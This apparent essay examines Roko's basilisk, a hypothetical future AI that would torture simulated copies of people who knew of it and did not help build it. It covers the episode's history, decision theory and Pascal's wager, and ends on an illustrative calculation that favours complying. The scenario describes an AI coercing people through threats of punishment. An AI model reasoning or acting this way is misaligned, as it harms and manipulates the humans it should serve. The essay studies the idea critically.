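# Pascal's Wager and Threats from a Future AI

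## The threat and the concepts needed to judge it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 about a future AI, far more capable than any human, that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The thought experiment got its name and its notoriety because the threat falls only on people who have thought of it or heard of it. Writers have often compared the scenario to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite.

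The threat is that a future AI will make you suffer if you don't help bring it about, and leave you alone if you do. You may die long before it exists, so in the usual version the AI builds a copy of your mind and torments the copy. The writer Tom Chivers, in a passage reproduced in July 2026 in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), describes the copy experiencing billions of years of torture.

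In this report, the punishing AI is this machine, and the target is the person it threatens. Before the AI exists, the target chooses either to comply, which means helping to create it, or to refuse. Follow-through means carrying out the punishment after the target has refused. A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to follow through when the time came. Nobody sends the target this threat, so it could work only through the target's own prediction of what the AI would do. A threat of this kind is called an acausal threat.

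The idea has frightened some people, but most of the forum users who first read it rejected it. The man who banned discussion of it also rejected it, mainly because he could not see what the AI would gain by punishing anyone.

### Roko's post of July 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, founded the community blog LessWrong in 2009. On 22 July 2010, a regular contributor with the username Roko published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden" there. He wrote that when people give nearly everything to the most efficient charities, their friends find them strange, potential partners avoid them, and they have no money left to spend on signaling status. The next day Roko published a second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the passage that the basilisk comes from.

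Roko was discussing a plan for making a very powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky had suggested that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko asked how an AI with that goal would treat the people who could have hastened its arrival. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, spells out the reasoning. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent AI could save many of them, so it would prefer to have existed sooner. Donations towards reducing existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or ruin its prospects, would speed up its creation. Donors who expected to be punished for giving too little would give more.

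Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income. Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act that one might not want to perform later. He added that the AI would be most likely to punish people who had already considered that it might punish them. He granted that this would be unjust, but thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would accept this kind of injustice.

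Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way, according to LessWrong's current article on the episode. Popular accounts usually reverse this, saying that he urged his readers to fund the AI so that it would spare them. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, reports an exchange that confirms Roko's position. Another user had objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring an angry mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's research institute than to bring it money. Roko agreed, saying he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the AI to have a different goal, one that ruled out negative incentives against people working to reduce the risks.

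Bensinger traces the error to confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q". Someone who says that a certain AI would torture people who did not help it may well be arguing against that AI. He adds that the websites that describe the basilisk as a way to extract donations never cite a case of anyone using it that way.

The correction is right about recruitment, but the post also had advice for the individual donor. In the longer extracts that RationalWiki preserves, Roko considers giving more to escape punishment, and observes that people who reason this way might be the most likely to be punished. The "trick" in his title was a way to avoid punishment that relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket will then win in some branch, and if he has committed to giving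 the winnings away, he has met the AI's demand for the price of the ticket. The post therefore included the target's dilemma, which resembles Pascal's, although Roko mainly used it as evidence against an AI design.

### The ban and the believers

Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic. In the notice he left, he cited psychological damage to some readers. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario correct. He had feared that some unknown variant of it might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. Knowledge that harms the people who learn it, or lets them harm others, is called an information hazard. He has also called the removal a huge mistake.

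The ban did not achieve its purpose. It drew attention to the idea and removed the comments in which users had refuted it, so a frightened reader could find the threat more easily than the answers. Outsiders inferred from the ban that the forum believed the argument, and the magazine *Slate* asserted in 2014 that at least some members did. LessWrong's article objects that such accounts rest only on the moderators' behaviour. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

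Accounts differ on how many people took the basilisk seriously. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had nightmares about it. Some months later, he wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and put the probability that worried him at about 1 in 500. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed readers kept emailing them. The LessWrong user Gwern, however, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously, and remarked that the people most confident about who believed it never seemed to know any believers.

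The only count comes from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership, reproduced by RationalWiki, which included a question about whether respondents had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents were self-selected, and only about half of the survey's 3,083 participants answered this question. More importantly, the question was about anxiety, and people can be anxious about something they think is false. The figures support the claim that the idea distressed a minority, but they don't measure how many people believed it or changed their behavior because of it.

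In 2025 the basilisk was in the news again because of Ziz LaSota, whom American authorities describe as the apparent leader of a group known as the Zizians. The authorities link the group to six deaths, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam, 2025), in the *New York Times*, quotes a blog post in which LaSota said she had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) also includes the basilisk among the terms it picks out from Evan Ratliff's *Wired* report on the group.

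None of this is evidence that the idea caused a crime. Moise (2026) reported in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. LaSota pleads not guilty to a federal weapons charge. The belief Beam quotes is also close to the reverse of Roko's scenario. LaSota feared hostile AIs as the penalty for trying to help the world, whereas Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people who do not help enough.

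### Expected utility

Pascal's argument and the AI threat both concern choices made under uncertainty. The standard way to evaluate such choices is to calculate the expected utility of each act, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a traveller has paid £200 for a ticket and can buy cancellation cover for £10. She thinks there is a 3% chance that she will have to cancel, and every pound matters equally to her. Without the cover, her expected loss is 0.03 × £200, or £6. That is less than £10, so she should not buy it. If the ticket had cost £2,000, her expected loss would be £60 and she should buy the cover.

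The same calculation gives the probability at which the two options are equally good, which is the price of the cover divided by the loss it prevents. This is 10/200, or 5%, for the cheap ticket and 0.5% for the expensive one. The larger the loss, the smaller the chance that justifies paying. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero is enough, which is what gives Pascal's argument its force. The AI threat relies on the same relation, with a very large punishment in place of an infinite one.

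Buying insurance has no bearing on whether the traveller falls ill. The target's choice, however, is supposedly linked to what the AI will do, although the AI does not exist yet and cannot affect earlier events. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities should go into the sum in such a case, and they usually debate this using Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

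The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis of it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

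Causal decision theory is the view that an act should be judged only by what it causes. A player who holds it reasons that her choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 and taking one is worth 1,000,000*q*. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

Evidential decision theory is the view that we should judge an act by the outcome we would expect on learning that we had done it. A player who accepts this view treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then on learning that she had taken one box she would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. On learning that she had taken both, she would expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more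 than 50.05% of the time.

Functional decision theory is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. To forecast the player's choice well, the predictor must have had some model of how she decides, so her decision procedure affected both the forecast and her actual choice. A player whose procedure yields "one box" gets the million and a player whose procedure yields "both" does not, so under this theory she takes one box. She does not have to believe that her choice changes the past. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

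The same disagreement arises in the prisoner's dilemma, which is closer to Roko's argument because it involves two agents. Two players each cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, facing the same choice at the same moment. A causal decision theorist notes that defecting pays more whether the copy cooperates ($15 against $10) or defects ($1 against nothing). She defects, the copy does too, and each gets $1. An evidential decision theorist expects the copy to do whatever she does, so she compares $10 with $1 and cooperates. A functional decision theorist also cooperates, reasoning that a single procedure produces both moves.

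These two theories give different advice in other cases. In one imagined case, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that both inclines them to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so on the simplest reading an evidential decision theorist abstains. Her defenders reply that she can already feel the inclination, so smoking gives her no further evidence. Causal and functional decision theorists smoke if they enjoy it, because abstaining would not remove the lesion, and the lesion neither runs nor predicts anyone's decision procedure.

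Roko's argument needs a link like the one between the player and her copy, but between agents who exist at different times. LessWrong's article illustrates it with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the program, so she knows how Bob will act before he exists. If the program showed that Bob was a causal decision theorist, she would have no need to worry, because he could not change her past choice and would see no point in using resources to respond to it. If Bob reasons in the other way, he may regard his decision and Alice's forecast of it as products of the same procedure. He may then see a reason to be an agent who punishes, much as Newcomb's player has a reason to be someone who takes one box.

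Roko drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an earlier theory related to functional decision theory. In the example, Alice also has an exact copy of Bob's program, and Yudkowsky doubts that any human has that kind of knowledge about a future AI.

### The comparison with Pascal

RationalWiki's editors introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, and the label is still used. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares the two with the remark that "both bets assume a vengeful Almighty". Roko made the comparison himself in 2020 to say that his scenario is defeated by an old objection to Pascal's wager, that rival gods could reward and punish the opposite choices. Bensinger is more skeptical of the label and suspects it comes partly from a habit of equating strange ideas with the most similar religious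 ones.

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments. Singler reads the expectation of a superintelligent being with purposes of its own as a case of implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form among people who do not count it as religion. The case interests her because LessWrong's members openly set their pursuit of rationality against religion. Her claim is about where the idea comes from and what sort of belief it is. Religious origins do not settle whether an argument is sound, so the likeness to Pascal's Wager has to be tested part by part.

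To judge the argument, we first have to ask what Pascal's reasoning requires and how much of it depends on an infinite reward. Even a very long punishment is finite, so how probable must it be before complying is worthwhile? Could a future AI carry out the punishment at all, when the target may be dead and most traces of the target's mind lost? If it could, would punishing be worthwhile for the AI? If so, does any of the three decision theories favour giving in? And do threats from other possible AIs, including some that would punish the people who complied, cancel this one? All of these questions bear on whether such a wager can work for anything less than an omnipotent being with unlimited resources.

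## What Pascal's wager needs in order to work

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician and one of the founders of probability theory, left the wager among the notes published after his death as the *Pensées* (1670). The passage fills two pieces of paper, with writing in all directions, and commentators still disagree about how to divide it up. Pascal grants that we don't know whether God exists and, without trying to prove it, asks what a person who doesn't know should do.

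The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* finds three main arguments in Pascal's passage, all concluding that one should wager for God. The second and third each address a difficulty in the one before. Philosophers usually mean the third argument when they refer to "Pascal's wager", but the first two show why he needed an infinite reward.

### Three arguments for the same bet

The first argument uses no probabilities. One option superdominates another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best outcome and it does strictly better in at least one possible state of the world. Pascal claims that wagering for God superdominates wagering against God: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

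| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| You wager for God | You gain everything | No change |
| You wager against God | Misery | No change |

The worst outcome of wagering for God is no change, which is also the best outcome of wagering against. But someone certain that there is no God expects no change either way, so the table gives her no reason to prefer the top row. The right-hand column is also doubtful, because a religious life requires sacrifices. Pascal's imagined opponent replies that he "may perhaps wager too much". The target of the AI threat could make the same complaint, since she loses the money and years she gives to the project even if no AI ever punishes anyone.

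Pascal's second argument therefore treats the religious life as a stake. He supposes equal chances of winning and losing and a stake of one life, then asks how large the prize must be. Each figure in the table is the player's result after subtracting the stake.

| | God exists (probability 1/2) | God does not exist (probability 1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for a prize of two lives | +1 | −1 | 0 |
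| Wager for a prize of three lives | +2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Wager for an eternity of happy life | ∞ | −1 | ∞ |
| Do not wager | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a player stakes one life at even odds, she may accept or refuse the bet when the prize is two lives, but she should accept when it is three. Pascal's wager offers far more than three.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the probability of God's existence is one half, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning isn't one half. The philosopher Thomas Morris is more sympathetic, and imagines someone whose evidence for and against God is evenly balanced. That may describe some of Pascal's readers, but the argument doesn't work for a reader who thinks God's existence is unlikely.

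Pascal saw that with an infinite prize he did not need the half. Any chance above zero would do, and this is the third argument. Philosophers now usually state it with three premises:

1. The possible outcomes have the values in the table below, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite numbers.
2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a probability, *p*, that is greater than zero and not infinitesimally small.
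3. Rationality requires you to perform the act with the greatest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The calculation needs two rules for infinity. Adding a finite number to it leaves it infinite, and so does multiplying it by any positive number. Then:

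Expected utility of wagering for God = *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ = ∞

Expected utility of wagering against God = *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃ = a finite number

Even if *p* is one in a billion, the first line is still infinite. The size of *f*₁ makes no difference either, so no finite stake is too large. This answers the opponent who feared wagering too much.

Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will. He advised the unbeliever to act like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came, so "wagering" means taking up a way of life and keeping to it. Critics have questioned whether this would work and whether it is honest. Those objections have less force against the AI threat, because a target can comply by outward acts, such as giving money to a project, without believing anything in particular about it.

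### Reward and punishment

The only infinite value in the standard table is a reward. Philosophers dispute the value of the "misery" that awaits those who wager against God if God exists. Hacking takes it to be damnation, and Michael Martin gives it a value of minus infinity, but Howard Sobel takes it to be finite. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, find this hard to reconcile with an infinite punishment.

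Writers less concerned with Pascal's own views often add an infinite penalty. Jackson and Rogers's *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* assigns minus infinity to unbelief if God exists. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* mentions gods who might impose infinite penalties on people who believe in the wrong god.

Roko's scenario has a punishment but no reward, since the AI does nothing to those who comply. It therefore resembles the disputed box in Pascal's table more than the undisputed one. The third premise would still favour complying if refusing carried any positive chance of an infinitely bad outcome and complying carried none, because refusing would then have an expected utility of minus infinity and complying a finite one. But anyone who defends the AI threat in this form has to argue for the infinite punishment independently, because Pascal's text gives little support for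 it.

### Doubts about the premises

Decision theorists usually derive utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. If those preferences obey certain axioms, we can assign each outcome a utility so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This result is the usual justification for Pascal's third premise.

One of the axioms is continuity. If you prefer salvation to $1, and $1 to nothing, continuity requires that there be some gamble between salvation and nothing that you value at exactly $1. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls the chance of salvation. As you turn it down, you should reach a setting where the gamble is worth $1. If salvation has infinite utility, there is no such setting, because the gamble is worth more than $1 at any chance above zero and less than $1 at zero.

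In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) shows that two more axioms fail. One of them, that you should prefer a better chance of the better prize, is hard to give up. Bartha credits Edward McClennen with the general objection that Pascal, by putting an infinite number in the table, undermines the reason for thinking that people should maximize expected utility at all.

It is also unclear what infinite utility would be like for a person. Jackson and Rogers suggest that someone could enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any moment but could enjoy it forever. This makes infinite utility easier to understand, and it means that the reward or punishment would have to be endless.

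Some philosophers reject the second premise by giving God's existence a probability of zero. Zero times infinity is zero under the usual rules, so only *f*₁ and *f*₃ are left to compare, and nothing in the argument makes *f*₁ larger. An atheist could defend the zero by arguing that the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being contradicts itself. Many theorists, however, accept regularity, the principle that only contradictions should get probability zero. A punishing AI involves no obvious contradiction, so under regularity the target should not give it probability zero, and a good reply to the AI threat should not depend on her doing so.

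She might instead decline to assign a probability. Pascal says of God's existence that "Reason can decide nothing here", and someone with no evidence on a question may reasonably refuse to put a number on it. She then has no probability to multiply by infinity. She might also assign an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal’s Wager*, argues that anyone who allows infinite utilities has little reason to exclude infinitesimal probabilities. The product of the two has no definite value, so she can't use the calculation to decide whether to wager for God.

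The St Petersburg game casts doubt on the third premise. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Yet it seems absurd to pay every penny one has for a single game. If expected value is a poor guide there, it may also be a poor guide in Pascal's case, which likewise offers only one try and a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

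The table also leaves out rival gods, just as the AI threat leaves out rival AIs. For now, we can grant Pascal all three premises.

### The coin toss

Even then the conclusion doesn't follow. The philosopher Antony Duff made this point in 1986, and Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed it. Pascal assumed that only wagering for God has infinite expected utility. Consider someone who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Her expected utility is:

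½ × ∞ + ½ × [*p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃] = ∞

This expected value is the same as for wagering outright. She could replace the coin with a lottery that has a million tickets, and wager for God only if ticket number one wins. Her expected value would still be infinite, because a millionth of infinity is infinity. Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies because they mix the two original options using a chance device.

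Hájek then argues that the objection doesn't need coins or lotteries. If you ignore the wager and go for a beer, there is still some small chance that you will end up wagering for God, perhaps years later, and that chance times infinity is infinite. Even a devil-worshipper has some chance of converting. So every act has the same infinite expected utility. The argument was attractive because an infinite reward made the exact probability of God's existence irrelevant, but it makes the exact probability of wagering for God irrelevant too.

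A threat of infinite punishment has a matching problem, because a target who sets out to comply may lose her income or change her mind. If there is any chance that she will end up among those who refused, complying has an expected utility of minus infinity, just as refusing does, so on this calculation the threat gives her no reason to comply.

George Schlesinger proposed that when several acts have infinite expected utility, we should choose the one that makes the prize most probable. That rules out the coin, the lottery and the beer. Hájek finds the principle plausible at first sight, but he points out that Pascal's argument doesn't include it, so adding it means admitting that the original was invalid.

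### Can the wager be repaired?

*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (Monton 2011) defends the original wager. Suppose you roll a die and resolve to believe in God only if it lands on one. If it lands on another number, you are still an unbeliever and face the same choice as before. If rolling was rational the first time, it is rational now, so you should keep rolling until a one comes up, which with probability 1 will happen after a finite number of rolls. Since you can foresee this, Monton argues, you may as well believe straight away.

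Hájek claimed that a losing roll changes nothing, because whatever you do next still has infinite expected utility. Monton answers with the example of a raffle. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost. Likewise, the plan you made before the roll loses its value once you lose the roll.

Robertson then imagined a person who rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on. Her chance of never rolling a one is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches one half, so she may never wager for God. Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied that an idealized person could make uncountably many rolls in any stretch of time, and would be certain to wager for God eventually. They admitted that no real person could do this, but thought that we should act as our idealized selves would end up acting.

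Monton's caveats matter more than his argument about dice. Someone could resolve to stay an atheist for fifty years and then believe. There is some chance that she will live that long, so the plan has infinite expected utility, and she won't lose a roll and have to reconsider during those fifty years. Monton also accepts that he has no answer for people who might come to believe without trying. That describes almost everyone, so his reply addresses the coin toss but not the beer example.

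Jackson and Rogers agree that there is a mathematical problem but call it "structural", not "substantive", because it is plainly rational to prefer some infinite goods to others. For example, suppose two heavens offer equal and everlasting happiness, but you have a 0.000001 chance of getting into the first and a 0.999999 chance of getting into the second. Anyone would choose the second, although the usual arithmetic gives both an infinite expected utility. Likewise, an eternity of ecstasy is better than an eternity of mild contentment.

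They propose comparing prospects by the ratio of their totals over longer and longer finite periods. If one heaven gives 1 unit of happiness a day and another gives 100, the totals are always in the ratio 1 to 100, however long we wait. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager halves the expected reward for every period, so it is worse than wagering outright.

This method also makes any finite reward or punishment negligible next to an infinite one. Jackson and Rogers give an example in which one worldview promises an afterlife of 100 trillion years. That worldview leads at first, but its rewards become negligible when the comparison is extended far enough, because other worldviews in the example promise endless afterlives. The punishments that people attribute to the AI would also become negligible.

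Bartha's repair keeps expected utility but measures how good an outcome is relative to another outcome, starting from some baseline *Z* that is no better than either. Outcome *A* is infinitely good relative to *B* if *B* is not preferable to any gamble that gives *A* with a positive probability, however small, and *Z* otherwise. This definition refers only to preferences between gambles, so it doesn't require defining an infinite amount of value.

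Bartha then measures every outcome against the best one. Salvation has a value of 1 relative to itself, and each earthly outcome has a value of 0 relative to salvation.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Toss a coin to decide | 1 if heads, 0 if tails | 0 | *p*/2 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

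If *p* is 0.01, wagering outright scores 0.01 and tossing the coin scores 0.005, so the two no longer tie. Wagering for God beats the alternatives for any ordinary positive value of *p*.

Hájek had argued that every such repair faces a dilemma. Pascal thought salvation was the best thing possible, so adding to it should not make it better. Yet halving the chance of salvation must make a gamble worse, or tossing a coin to decide whether to believe would be as good as believing. Ordinary infinity meets the first condition but fails the second. Mathematicians have devised other infinite numbers that meet the second, but adding 1 to one of these gives a larger number, so something could in principle be better than salvation. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. Bartha believes his ratios meet both conditions.

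We can judge the AI threat without settling this, because its defenders don't have to claim that the AI's torment is the worst thing possible. The coin toss is a serious objection to Pascal's original argument, but a repaired version can withstand it. The problem doesn't arise when the stakes are finite, since half of a finite punishment is smaller than the whole.

Bartha admits, though, that calling salvation infinitely valuable already means ranking any chance of it, however tiny, above any earthly good. This limits how far the repaired argument can persuade anyone. The mathematics shows that a person with those preferences can be consistent, but it gives no reason to adopt them. Someone who would not give up everything she has for a one-in-a-trillion chance of salvation doesn't value salvation the way the table assumes, but she has made no mistake in her calculations.

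### Pascal's Revenge

Hájek thinks that a reader who rejects one of the premises still has to worry about infinities. Suppose she allows a one-in-a-billion chance that Pascal's premises are all true. If they are, every act has infinite expected utility, as the example of the beer showed. One billionth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected utility for her too, even though she rejects the argument. Hájek's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Pascal's Revenge.

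The problem gets worse if she also allows some chance of an infinitely bad outcome. Her calculation then contains infinity minus infinity, which has no defined value, so she can't rank her options.

Neither result is a reason to wager for God or to help build an AI. If every act ties, refusing is as good as complying, and if no act has a defined value, the calculation can't rank complying above refusing. It also couldn't rank eating lunch above setting fire to her house. Hájek argues that practical reasoning is surely not useless, so something must be wrong either with decision theory or with putting this kind of infinity into it.

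Bartha's ratios and the method of Jackson and Rogers would both break the tie, but a small chance of an infinite outcome would again outweigh everything finite. A person could then spend her life pursuing whichever infinite prospect seemed least improbable. Someone who refuses to assign infinite utilities avoids both the tie and this pursuit. Continuity gives her a principled reason to refuse, so she needs no special rule against religion or AI.

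### Does the wager require an omnipotent being?

The objection that Pascal's reasoning doesn't extend to a future AI is partly right. On this view, the reasoning works only for an omnipotent being, because God could keep any promise and carry out any threat and a machine could not. To see which part is right, we need to separate the things that omnipotence would supply.

| What an omnipotent God would have | What it contributes to the calculation |
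|---|---|
| An unlimited payoff to give | The infinite entry in the table |
| No cost in delivering it | A reason to think that God would not hold back to save resources |
| Certain knowledge of who complied | Confidence that the payoff goes to the right people |
| No one able to prevent delivery | Confidence that the payoff arrives at all |

Strictly speaking, the knowledge belongs to omniscience, but Pascal's God has both.

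None of the three premises is about power. The calculation needs an infinite entry for one option, a finite entry for the other, and a positive probability that the table is correct. In principle, those conditions could hold if the being had limited power, or if there were no being at all. Jackson and Rogers describe a possibility raised by Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. The table would then contain infinite entries even though nobody had decided to reward the atheists.

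Some arguments about this world also involve infinite stakes. The philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested that nuclear Armageddon has infinite negative utility. In the 1970s, some opponents of research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) wanted a total ban if there was even the smallest possibility of creating an unstoppable germ. These harms may not be infinite, but if they were, the reasoning would have the same form as Pascal's without involving an omnipotent being.

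For the wager to work, the infinite payoff has to depend on the choice, so it can't appear in both rows. The encyclopedia's article mentions endless reincarnation, which could bring an infinite total of happiness or misery without any god. But if we will all be reborn forever whatever we do, that gives us no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Pascal's argument requires a God who wants to reward only those who wager for him, and omnipotence doesn't guarantee this. J. L. Mackie raised the possibility that God has already chosen whom to save, whatever they do. Nicholas Rescher considered a forgiving God who would also reward those who wagered against him, and William James suspected that God might not reward people who believed for mercenary reasons. Each of these gods could be omnipotent, and each would change the payoffs in Pascal's table.

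Omnipotence makes the premises easier to believe, though it is not one of them and is not enough to establish them. If God can do anything, it is less strange to suppose he could give someone an unending life, and we need not ask where the resources would come from or who might stop him. For an AI, those questions need answers based on evidence, including whether it could have unlimited resources.

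How much the answers matter depends on whether the punishment is infinite. Suppose the target first thinks that refusing has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the punishment. She then learns that the AI would have trouble identifying her and would gain little by punishing her, so she lowers her estimate to 1 in 10 million. If the punishment is infinite, her expected loss is infinite at both estimates, and what she learned makes no difference. If the punishment is 1,000,000 units, her expected loss falls from 100,000 units to a tenth of a unit. Suppose she would lose 10 units by complying and would remove the risk entirely. She had a strong reason to comply at the first estimate, but at the second she would lose more by complying than she expects to lose by refusing.

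## Writing the AI threat as a wager with finite stakes

The AI threat fits into a table like Pascal's if we replace his infinite reward with a finite punishment. Let *c* be what the target loses by complying and *H* the harm she suffers if the AI punishes her. We measure both against the life she would have if she refused and was never punished, which we set to 0. The table shows Pascal's values on the left and the AI threat's on the right.

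| | God exists | There is no God | An AI punishes those who refused | No AI punishes anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God, or comply | ∞ | *f*₁ | −*c* | −*c* |
| Wager against God, or refuse | *f*₂ | *f*₃ | −*H* | 0 |

The one enormous entry in Pascal's half of the table is a prize in the top row, while the one in the AI's half is a penalty in the bottom row, and nothing in that half is better than 0. Someone who wagers for God may gain everything, but a target who complies loses *c* whatever happens and can at best avoid losing more. She is like the traveller who buys cancellation cover. Roko's AI is otherwise benevolent, so its arrival might do a great deal of good, but that good would not go only to the people who complied. If the target thinks her own help would bring about part of it, she can subtract that part from *c*.

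Pascal could ignore *f*₁ because his prize was infinite. With a finite punishment, the size of *c* matters.

The AI would want work or money, not belief, and the target doesn't know how much is enough. Roko's post mentioned people who gave less than all of their disposable income. A target might give away a tenth of her income for the rest of her life and still count as having refused.

People who have never heard of the AI make no choice about it, so the table has no row for them, but they would get 0 in both columns. If the threat were real, hearing about it could only make a person worse off, whereas someone who hears Pascal's argument learns of a possible gain. Anyone who believed in the threat would therefore have a reason not to tell others about it. But other people's exemption changes nothing for a reader who already knows about the threat, and her regret at having heard of the AI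 is not evidence that it will exist.

Finally, nobody's bet affects whether God exists, so Pascal could use the same probability *p* in both rows. But an AI will exist only if people build it, and complying means helping them. If everyone refused, there would be no AI to punish anyone, so each target has something to fear only if she expects others to build it without her.

### The test for complying

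We therefore need two probabilities. Let *q*_R be the chance that the AI punishes the target if she refuses, and *q*_C the chance that some AI punishes her equally harshly if she complies. Then:

Expected utility of complying = −*c* − *q*_C × *H*

Expected utility of refusing = −*q*_R × *H*

Complying is better only if the first figure is higher than the second, which means:

(*q*_R − *q*_C) × *H* > *c*

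The left-hand side is the expected harm she avoids by complying. As in the traveller's case, dividing both sides by *H* gives the break-even probability, *c*/*H*. If refusing raises the chance of punishment by exactly this much, complying and refusing are equally good.

A high chance of punishment does not by itself make complying worthwhile. If she were certain that an AI would torture everyone, including those who helped it, she would gain nothing by helping. If helping one AI exposed her to punishment by another, *q*_C could equal or exceed *q*_R.

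To estimate *q*_R, we can break it into four factors:

*q*_R = chance that the AI exists × chance that it is able to punish × chance that it follows through × chance that the punishment reaches this target

Each factor assumes the ones before it. The chance of follow-through, for example, is the chance that an AI that already exists and can punish people like her would choose to do so. The last factor covers whether the AI could identify her and whether she would count as someone who knew and refused. Because all four things have to happen, *q*_R can't be higher than the smallest factor. A known danger of this method is that slightly too much doubt at each step compounds into far too much doubt overall, since halving each of the four factors makes *q*_R sixteen times smaller.

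### An example with invented numbers

Suppose we measure everything in days of good life, and the target would lose 1,000 of them by complying, or a little under three years. The AI would torment a copy of her for a billion years, and she minds this as much as her own torment. A billion years is about 365 billion days, so if each day of torment outweighs nearly three good days, *H* is about 1 trillion. The break-even probability is then 1,000 divided by 1 trillion, or 1 in a billion.

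The values below are only illustrations, and no evidence supports them.

| Factor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| The AI exists | 1 in 10 |
| It is able to punish | 1 in 100 |
| It follows through | 1 in 1,000 |
| The punishment reaches this target | 1 in 10 |
| All four (*q*_R) | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose also that complying removes the risk, so that *q*_C is 0. She gives up 1,000 days by complying and avoids an expected loss of 100,000, so she should comply.

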